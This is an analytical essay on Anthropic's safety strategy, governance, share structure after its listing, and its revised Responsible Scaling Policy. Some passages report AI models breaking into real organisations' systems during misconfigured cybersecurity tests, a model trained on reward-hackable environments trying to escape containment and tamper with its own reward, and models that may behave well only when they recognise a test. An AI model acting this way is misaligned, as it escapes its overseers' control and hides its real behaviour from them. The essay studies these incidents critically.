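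Mowshowitz grants that the theory is partly right, since careless developers can make the risks worse and he thinks safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems. He complains on thezvi that Amodei asserts the rest instead of arguing for it, and says Amodei has to, because no other view could justify Anthropic's strategy. That is a reason to look closely at Amodei's case, but a convenient belief can still be true. Mowshowitz also says, based on his own conversations with Anthropic's staff, that many of them expect to "muddle through" because they are better at operations than their rivals, and think all the problems are ordinary engineering ones (thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*).

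The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the problem is much harder. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risk very small, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. He takes into account the labs' hope that AI will speed up safety research, but considers their plans for this vague. America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he wants, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China.

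Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. Lifland welcomes the proposal, but his group's modelling, which he says is very uncertain, suggests it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. On Amodei's theory, two extra months for testing and repair could be valuable. But if Lifland is right, a lab could follow the rule perfectly and still be years away from knowing what it needed to know.

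In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers described the state of the science in terms closer to Lifland's than to Amodei's. According to Nolan, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team but was writing in a personal capacity, said that existing methods could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but not dependably align them.

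Hubinger's estimate of the odds doesn't strictly contradict Amodei. Amodei was describing what good choices could achieve, while Hubinger was predicting what will happen, which depends on the choices of every company in the field, including bad ones. The missing plan is harder to reconcile with Amodei's optimism, because it is difficult to be confident that the right choices will make a risk very small when the head of alignment science can't yet say what those choices are. Amodei could answer that the plan will come in time, perhaps with help from the models. Nolan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI hope more powerful AI will work out how to make its successors safe. That hope depends on models becoming useful for alignment research before they become too dangerous to trust with it, and on people being able to check the models' work.

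Other people think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. A Bloomberg column in Mint quotes Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit and an Anthropic customer, who doubts that an "intelligence explosion" is as real as the company thinks and expects bottlenecks that will take years to solve. If he is right, alignment researchers have more time than they fear, and labs have less reason to race because a rival slightly ahead would not gain a permanent advantage. A lab that overestimates the risk of an explosion may therefore rush unnecessarily and raise the danger by taking less care.

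Critics question Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI came to look impossible. The Bloomberg column argues that by the company's logic nothing could ever make it stop, and Mowshowitz asks why Amodei assumes he would find out in time. Anthropic could make the promise more specific by naming in advance the test results or failed experiments that would change its mind. That would leave it less room to reinterpret the evidence.

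### Mistakes in testing and safeguards

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack imaginary targets in a sealed simulation, and their instructions stated that they had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet.

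Anthropic had found the three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth break-in that August. The break-in had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic then used an automated system to scan roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

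The company's explanation also changed. It walked back the statement to Congress on Calvin's list, which had blamed the misconfiguration. By 31 August, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, it was naming two faults in the models that might have contributed: they had tended to explain away evidence against their first assumption, and they had pursued the task recklessly. Blaming the misconfiguration was more comfortable for a company that sells the models, so the first explanation may reflect self-serving judgement, but it could also have been an honest first guess.

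Anthropic also admitted that it should not have relied on a single layer of protection to contain its models. When it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it found that more than 10% of those in use had problems such as broken tasks or openings for reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, that model tried to escape its containment and tamper with its own reward, which it had not done to a comparable degree before the training. This gives Amodei's theory some support, because Anthropic found a cause it could fix. But ordinary, unintended flaws in training could produce dangerous behaviour, and they were present at the lab that probably worries most about it.

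Another mistake was an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for biological and chemical misuse, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and in the same report it raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had been willing to annoy biologists and lose customers for the sake of these filters, but that willingness did not ensure that they worked.

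### Why low risk today doesn't settle the matter

Anthropic's August report nevertheless rated the risk of catastrophe as low. The rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since February. METR reviewed that part of the report in October, and Mowshowitz summarised its verdict on thezvi as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low. The review was light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and METR did not change its conclusions.

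In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but its reasons did not support it, and the same method could have given the same reassuring answer about a more dangerous model.

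These reviews are good evidence that the models of early and mid-2026 were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence about later models, because a careful lab's current models would probably look safe whether good practice is enough or alignment is very hard. If alignment is very hard, the worst failures would begin only when models could outwit the people checking them. Suppose an observer gives each theory a 50% chance, and that current models would look safe 95% of the time if good practice is enough and 85% of the time if alignment is very hard. With these invented numbers, learning that current models look safe should raise the observer's estimate that good practice is enough only from 50% to 53%.

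Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current ones. That is reasonable as long as each model resembles the last, but the report acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass the same tests as one that always behaves well.

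The break-ins show that a lab can fail to contain a model it believes it has contained, but not whether alignment is a hard scientific problem or a long list of fixable faults. Trends would be more informative than any single incident. Executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI say their more powerful models usually follow instructions better, though the consequences are worse when they don't. That improvement would support Amodei's theory if it continued when models couldn't tell they were being tested, while failures that became harder to detect as models grew stronger would support Lifland's.

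### How a lab might correct itself

Amodei expects detailed public analyses of risk to improve society's oversight of AI, and he doesn't claim that Anthropic avoids mistakes. On this view, a caring lab looks for its errors, publishes them and lets others look too. The record gives this some support. Anthropic itself disclosed the break-ins and the gap in its classifiers. It found the fourth break-in while collecting transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for outside review uncovered it before the reviewers had read anything. METR criticised the February report and expected Anthropic to revise it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called METR's later study of research speed "a good illustration of why we think evaluators are a good idea" (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

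Risk reports also require a company to write down the weaknesses in its own case, which is similar to the one remedy that worked in the lawsuit experiments. An indifferent company would have less reason to do this thoroughly, so sincerity may well improve judgement over time, even if it doesn't guarantee good judgement at the start.

But Anthropic still decides much of what outsiders can examine. According to the Bloomberg column, it recently refused to let a British AI security agency test its latest model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and appoints some of its directors, can request an external review of the risk report, but as of August it had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* on thezvi. METR takes no money from the labs, but it has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people who work there.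 One co-author of its study of research speed was offered a job by Anthropic during the project and declined. Such ties make reviewers more likely to share the lab's assumptions, even if they are honest, and averaging several opinions removes much less error when the people giving them are wrong in the same way.

Anthropic could learn from four break-ins because their damage was limited. If Lifland is right about superintelligence, the first serious mistake could leave nobody to correct it. He accepts that, given the current state of risk assessment, any decision to block a model will involve contested judgement calls. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he thinks this is better than trusting companies to judge the dangers of their own work accurately.

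## Whether a company keeps its founders' motives

A chief executive who fears AI and judges the danger correctly still has to act through a company. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus discussed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), so its seven founders can't make most of its decisions themselves. An engineer decides whether to report an odd test result, and a lobbyist chooses the wording of a draft law. Some of these people joined because they fear AI, and others because of the pay or because the work interests them. Investors and suppliers acquire claims on the company as it grows, and nearly everyone connected with it comes to depend on its survival.

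### How organisations drift from their purpose

The sociologist Robert Michels studied this process in Europe's socialist parties. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that even organisations founded to promote democracy end up under the control of a few leaders. A large party needs full-time officials, who soon know more about its affairs than the members do and become hard to replace. Their livelihoods depend on the party, so they grow reluctant to risk the party for its cause and start to treat its growth as the goal. In 1914, Germany's Social Democrats, who had long campaigned against war, voted in parliament to fund the First World War. They had several motives, including fear that the state would otherwise suppress their organisation.

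Philip Selznick described a different route in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor part of the American South. To protect itself from local opposition, the agency gave established farming organisations a say in its agricultural programme. Selznick called this co-optation. The farming organisations defended the agency politically, but its programme came to favour better-off farmers, and the agency sided with them against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

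If Michels's account applies to AI labs, their leaders are likely to become harder to remove as the labs grow, and to increasingly treat the lab's survival as necessary to its mission. If Selznick's account applies, whoever a lab depends on most is likely to gain influence over its policies, even without sharing its purpose. Both processes can happen even when everyone involved is sincere.

### OpenAI's board against its staff

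OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, so no shareholder could demand a return. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and was close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work). According to the Charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

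Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter while he worked there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The Charter promised that OpenAI would help a rival that shared its values and was close to building AGI. Amodei now runs Anthropic, one of the likelier candidates for that help, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the promise. The Charter left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified, and a company has little reason to decide that a rival it competes with every day does.

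Donations couldn't pay for the computing that larger models needed, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company that the non-profit controlled and in which investors and employees could hold stakes. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later. The directors still had no duty to increase profits, but they now governed a company whose employees and main supplier, Microsoft, stood to gain a great deal from its growth.

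In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. TIME reports that venture capitalists joined the pressure and that the dismissal endangered a valuation of more than $80 billion. Five days after the dismissal, Altman returned as chief executive, and two of the directors who had voted against him resigned. Microsoft, which had no seat on the old board, gained a non-voting seat on the new board and kept it until the following summer.

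The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Grossman and Hart's theory, that an owner decides whatever a contract doesn't cover, works best for assets that can't leave, such as a prison or a factory. Most of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, who could resign, and in computing that Microsoft supplied.

Employees probably had reasons besides money to side with Altman. The board's public complaint was about his candour, and it gave staff little explanation. Many employees probably trusted him more than directors they hardly knew, and some may have thought the company's collapse would do nothing for safety. The episode is strong evidence that a board needs the support, or at least the acquiescence, of its staff, but weaker evidence about how staff would react to a well-explained warning of catastrophe.

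The next attempt to change control of OpenAI met more effective resistance. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, partly because the two states insisted that the non-profit keep formal control. Under the version completed that October, the profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns.

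OpenAI's formal safety rule is now stricter than Anthropic's. Its certificate of incorporation requires the board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. OpenAI shelved the release of a new model over security concerns in September 2026, although liability and political pressure would also explain this. The rule may face a harder test if OpenAI lists its shares in 2027, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports it is considering.

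### What the law asks of Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity." Directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. They have legal protection as long as their decisions are informed and disinterested. The company must report on its progress at least every two years, but the law doesn't require an independent audit.

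Public benefit corporation status mostly gives sincere directors permission to act on their concern. A board could cite the public benefit to defend delaying a profitable model for safety's sake, but it could also release the model and say it had weighed the same interests. Delaware's courts have decided few cases about these corporations, so it is unclear how far a judge would let a board favor one interest over the others.

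Only shareholders who hold 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it, alone or as a group, can sue a board for neglecting the public benefit. Anthropic's stock market listing made this easier in one respect. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, or little more than a millionth of the company. A few wealthy people worried about catastrophe could buy that many and bring a case. They would still have to show that the directors had not balanced the interests at all or had balanced them carelessly, which is much harder than showing that the directors had balanced them wrongly.

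### The Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's safeguard against commercial pressure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees who elect directors through a special class of stock. The Trust started with one of five board seats and was to gain a second and then a third, giving it a majority. Advisers who helped design the Trust called it "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They explained that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

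The Trust can now elect and remove a majority of the board. It doesn't manage the company and can't directly dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees lost confidence in him, they would have to act through the directors, replacing them if necessary.

Anthropic added another source of control before it sold shares to the public. In the first confidential draft of its prospectus, the Trust had control and the founders had no special share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft created a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters no matter how many other shares Anthropic issues. The final structure has five classes of shares.

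| Class | Holder | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% altogether on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
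| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

A majority of the founders directs the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four people can therefore decide any ordinary shareholder vote. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes are split in proportion to the other shareholders' votes. The share has no fixed expiry date but disappears once most of the founders have left.

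Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to reverse the board's decision to fire Altman. At Anthropic, the founders and staff would be able to resist trustees who turned against Amodei through a formal vote. This makes a chaotic collapse less likely, but it also means that the Trust, which has no financial stake, doesn't have the final say.

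The change fits Michels's prediction that leaders become harder to remove. But Michels worried that entrenched leaders would abandon the members' cause, whereas Anthropic's founders say they are the people most committed to its mission. The prospectus describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their voting share protects that commitment from shareholders who might want to vote it out, but not from a change in the founders' own aims.

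It's also unclear how much the Trust would contribute on catastrophic risk. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees' expertise includes AI safety, but Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the current members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience running large institutions, which could help them spot poor management but would help less in judging whether a model had hidden goals.

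### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a record $81 billion offering, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Most of the money went to the company, which raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million at the offer price, and kept roughly 240 million, worth about $20 billion.

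The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, each will still have about $4 billion tied to the share price, and a 10% fall would cost each founder about $400 million and the causes that founder supports about $1.6 billion. The pledge weakens the ordinary profit motive, but it also gives the founders an altruistic reason to want a high share price, which could influence the same decisions. For example, a founder could easily justify releasing a model of doubtful safety if the proceeds were going to fight disease.

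Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its mission might cost them money. It said that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, and that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. Investors who bought shares despite these warnings will find it harder to complain if Anthropic puts safety first.

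Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", a line quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the document, although it also disclosed a delay in training a model.

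Anthropic's spending commitments may put more pressure on it than its new shareholders do. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal account of an earlier draft, which reported that the company owed about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, mostly without a right to cancel. It must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the computing. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion.

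Spread evenly, the $450 billion comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was $35 billion, so it has to keep growing to pay its bills. A long pause would stop much of that growth while the payments continued. But Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the share sales added roughly $105 billion. Together, these would cover more than three and a half years of cloud payments at $64 billion a year, if it had no other costs. Anthropic can afford to hold back a model for several months, but holding back for several years, as Lifland thinks may be necessary, would probably require new terms from its suppliers.

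Some of those suppliers are now part-owners. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC all took part in the private share sale. Anthropic created a class of shares without general voting rights for its business partners, which keeps formal power away from them and is a sensible defence against the co-optation that Selznick described. These partners can still influence Anthropic through contracts and supplies, since it can't train its models without them.

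Mowshowitz also finds in the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI speed up its own improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The survival of the business and the race to the top therefore both require the AI to speed up its own improvement.

### Samin's objection and Anthropic's answer

Before the prospectus appeared, Mikhail Samin had argued that Anthropic's governance doesn't secure its mission. He thought formal bodies mattered less than the daily decisions they rarely see, and said people familiar with the leaders' thinking had told him that the leaders did not base their decisions on the letter of the company's safety policies. He also doubted whether the directors the Trust appoints could dismiss the chief executive, because the agreement between Anthropic and its investors wasn't public. He thought the company would avoid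 upsetting investors even if they had no votes, because it needed to raise money.

Samin's main example is Senate Bill 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. One provision would have required companies that rent out computing power to verify their customers' identities. Samin says Anthropic lobbied hard against this provision because it affected Amazon, an important investor and supplier, even though it barely affected Anthropic itself. If he is right, this is a clear case of co-optation. But some of his sources are anonymous, and a company can oppose a rule that burdens its supplier out of ordinary self-interest, without any pressure from the supplier.

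Amodei has acknowledged that investors can acquire this kind of influence. In a message to staff about possible investment from Gulf states, he wrote that the implicit promise of future funding could give investors "some soft power". He said Anthropic should take what money it could get without conditions and "hold firm" if investors asked for more. That policy relies on the character of whoever negotiates with the investors, and Samin says a governance structure should make such reliance unnecessary.

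Samin also notes that the company's legal purpose is to develop AI responsibly. Directors who concluded that nobody could develop it safely would have to argue that "responsibly" sometimes means not developing it at all. A court might well accept that argument, since the purpose also refers to humanity's long-term benefit, but the wording doesn't specify when directors should stop.

Anthropic says it designed the Trust to make directors balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions would affect people far beyond the company. TIME reports that after Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried clients and investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Anthropic also states in its prospectus that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its purpose.

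The final structure only partly answers Samin's argument. It gives the founders much more protection from shareholders than most public companies have, so shareholders now seem unlikely to override the mission. But the founders' special share also makes the Trust, which was supposed to hold them to their word, less independent. Anthropic also still needs computing power and wants to keep pace with OpenAI, and no share class can remove those pressures.

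### When the company and its chief executive seem to disagree

Two documents that Anthropic sent to Congress suggest that the company doesn't always act as its chief executive's essays would lead a reader to expect. In June 2026, Amodei argued publicly that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. The draft bill that leaked in October did include federal controls, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought it set "an enormously high bar" for using them. He also read some of its language as apparently intended to stop states from blocking dangerous models themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted Calvin's analysis on his blog, thezvi, found the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing federal proposal, the Frontier Act. He wasn't sure that passing the draft would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

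A draft bill can be a bargaining position, and Anthropic may have proposed a weak federal power because it thought a strong one couldn't pass. Some people who want strict rules also prefer a single national law to fifty state laws. The draft is therefore only moderate evidence that Anthropic's lobbying had departed from Amodei's aims.

The letter about the hacking incidents is harder to reconcile with the founders' motives. In it, Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a faulty test set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the statement back. Amodei has long said that the public needs to hear about AI's dangers early, yet his company gave legislators a reassuring explanation of one of its most serious incidents while they were deciding how strictly to regulate it.

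Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled both documents better, but that doesn't show whether he had approved them in advance. If his staff wrote them without close supervision, his motives had lost some influence within the organisation, because people who deal with Congress for a company naturally try to protect it. If he approved them, protecting Anthropic's freedom to operate was among his own motives. Either way, anyone predicting the company's lobbying from his essays would have got part of it wrong.

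Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, had made a more general complaint when he resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter, quoted in Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." His job was to turn the company's concern into working safeguards, and the difficulty he described is the one Michels and Selznick explained in their books. But he was proud of his work there, and his fears extended to bioterrorism and other crises. The reported parts of his letter don't identify any decision in which Anthropic put its values aside.

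Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, objected more specifically to its plan to place advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. In 2024, Altman had described advertising as a last resort. The plan is a clear example of a company's need for revenue outweighing its chief executive's stated reluctance, though advertising isn't a catastrophic risk.

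### Founders and staff as a check

Anthropic's defenders can point out that all seven founders are still at the company and now control more of its votes than any investor. Businesses often lose their founders' purpose after the founders sell the company or retire, and neither has happened here. This is a good reason to expect Anthropic to resist shareholders who want it to care less about safety. It protects less against a slow change in the founders, who have spent five years competing with OpenAI and each have about $20 billion in shares.

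The staff may be a better check on the founders. Samin, although he distrusts the leadership, reports that employees objected to Anthropic's early resistance to Senate Bill 1047 and that the company then softened its position. If he is right, this is some of the best evidence that mission-minded employees can change the company's position. The employees' special share class should also help. Mowshowitz says its votes go almost entirely to employees in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have given up the most money have the most say.

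OpenAI's staff were powerful too, and they used their power to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Employees will check a leader only if they disagree with him and are prepared to act on it. Anthropic's employees tend to have joined because they trusted its leaders, and as Zarkesh observed, people who believe their company is humanity's best hope can excuse a lot to keep it ahead. New recruits may also care less about the danger. Samuel Marks has remarked that senior staff are more worried, which could mean that people become more concerned as they learn more, or equally that the company is hiring people who are less concerned than the early staff were.

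Employees who object also need to be able to say so. Until 2024, some of Anthropic's severance agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company or disclosing that they had agreed not to. After this became public that July, co-founder Sam McCandlish said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company would not enforce the clauses against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Coxon and Zarkesh have since openly criticised Anthropic's strategy.

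The listing may make such criticism easier. Employees who can sell their shares have less to lose by resigning than Coxon did, and some can now afford never to work again. But when the most worried employees leave, those who remain are, on average, less likely to object to the next decision. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, quit in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products". He then moved to Anthropic. His departure alerted the public to a problem at OpenAI and probably strengthened a more careful rival, but it left OpenAI with one fewer senior person arguing for caution.

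## Whether safety commitments hold under competition

Investors, suppliers and employees would put much less pressure on a lab if it had no rivals. A lab alone at the frontier could hold back a model for a year and lose little. When rivals are close behind, leaders who care about preventing catastrophe may still act much like leaders who don't. They may give in to the pressure or come to believe that waiting is dangerous, and the labs that do hold back may drop out of the field.

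### Pressure, belief and survival

Pressure is the easiest of these to recognise. A lab that waits while its rivals release better models loses customers, then researchers who want to work on the best models, then investors. Even a short wait is enough. Amodei said in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the American labs and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. A leader who gives way to pressure usually knows it. He would rather wait, so he should welcome a rule that makes everyone wait.

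Leaders can also come to believe that waiting would make the world less safe, because a more careless lab would take the lead. They then act as a lab under pressure would, but without feeling that they have given anything up. As in the two-lab example, this belief can be reasonable even when both labs would be safer if neither acted on it.

Competition can select against cautious labs even if no leader gives in to pressure or changes his mind. In an invented example, ten labs start at the frontier, and five of them would hold back a model that worried them. Each year a cautious lab has a 30% chance of falling behind for good, and each of the others has a 10% chance. After four years, about 1.2 cautious labs and 3.3 of the others remain on average, so the cautious share has dropped from half to roughly 27%. Real labs can recover, as Anthropic did after holding Claude back in 2022. But a leader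 who fears falling behind has a reason to abandon caution before that happens, since his lab could no longer set an example if it lost its influence.

### A change of mind or an excuse

Someone who has honestly concluded that waiting is dangerous will say the same things as someone who has talked himself into believing it, and both may feel equally sincere. The students in Babcock and colleagues' lawsuit experiments didn't notice that their roles had biased how they read the evidence, so asking leaders whether they are rationalising is unlikely to help.

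It is more useful for a lab to state in advance what would justify abandoning a promise, because outsiders can later check whether those things happened. METR suggested such conditions in 2023, when it was promoting the first safety frameworks. Under its proposal, a developer could continue despite inadequate safeguards if it thought rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. A lab that met those terms could still be mistaken, but it would have had to make an embarrassing admission to change course.

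Timing and consistency help too. A leader who changes his mind years before a promise becomes hard to keep is less suspect than one who does so the week before. And if a lab says it can't stop because its rivals won't, it should become more willing to stop when a rival does.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment that had made the first version famous.

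| Situation | First version, September 2023 | Third version, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind the models | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic's promise to delay depends on its having a "significant lead" |
| Rivals don't hold back | Anthropic might revise its key commitments | Anthropic may go ahead with a high-risk model, but must publish how its abilities and precautions "compare to those of relevant competitors" |

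The new policy also requires a roadmap of planned safety work and, every three to six months, a Risk Report covering both internal and released models. Anthropic can change the roadmap, but says it "will strive to avoid" weakening goals simply because it failed to meet them. A separate section lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Most of what Anthropic had seemed to promise to do alone now appears there as an industry-wide recommendation.

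### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and takes significant responsibility for it. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He began pushing for the change the following month, and it took about a year.

He says he wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that legislators could later require, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a main purpose. Anthropic's policy had always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that readers could easily think the company had bound itself to pause regardless of what they did, and says Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

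He thinks the old policy did some good. Making it hard to trick Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons required work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts they would have done it without a public goal. The results for security were more mixed. The policy prompted a large effort to stop thieves from copying Anthropic's models, especially by limiting how much data can leave its systems, but this may have drawn attention away from duller protections against more ordinary attacks.

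The next set of requirements worried Karnofsky more. He understood them to mean that once models reached certain abilities, Anthropic would have to protect them from theft by state-backed attackers. The leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or focusing on security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. Otherwise, staff could gamble on unlikely solutions, or make small improvements and hope that models didn't reach those abilities so soon.

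He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't reached the thresholds, or that the safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, and he saw little public benefit in doing so. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the temptation. It should be easier to write an honest Risk Report if an alarming conclusion doesn't automatically stop the business.

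Karnofsky argues against accepting the pause because a lab can lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can persuade others that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against biological misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused during that time, it would have looked "deluded and over-alarmist" and helped its rivals recruit staff and raise money.

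He doesn't rule out pausing alone in other circumstances, and says he has a private document describing when it might be right. But he has little confidence that anyone could turn those circumstances into a firm rule.

Karnofsky says the revision was above all a correction of design flaws, and that he already knew the prospects for regulation were poor. But the flaws were serious mainly because Anthropic had competitors. Without them, it could wait until its defences were ready, and he says slowing down might be right if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. His account is therefore a clear example of competition changing what a caring lab believes it should do, whether or not the new belief is correct.

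Karnofsky's case does fairly well on timing. He started arguing for the change a year before it happened, when no particular model was at stake, although the leadership could already see that the promise might soon require large sacrifices. His case does less well on conditions stated in advance. Anthropic said the risk from its current models was not high and replaced the rule, rather than announcing that rivals had forced it to continue unsafely. Karnofsky argues that invoking the exception would have taught other labs that they could drop a commitment whenever it became inconvenient without alarming anyone. He may be right, but replacing the rule early also let Anthropic avoid the admission that METR's conditions would have required. Publishing his private document would give outsiders something to check next time.

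### What a sincere promise is worth

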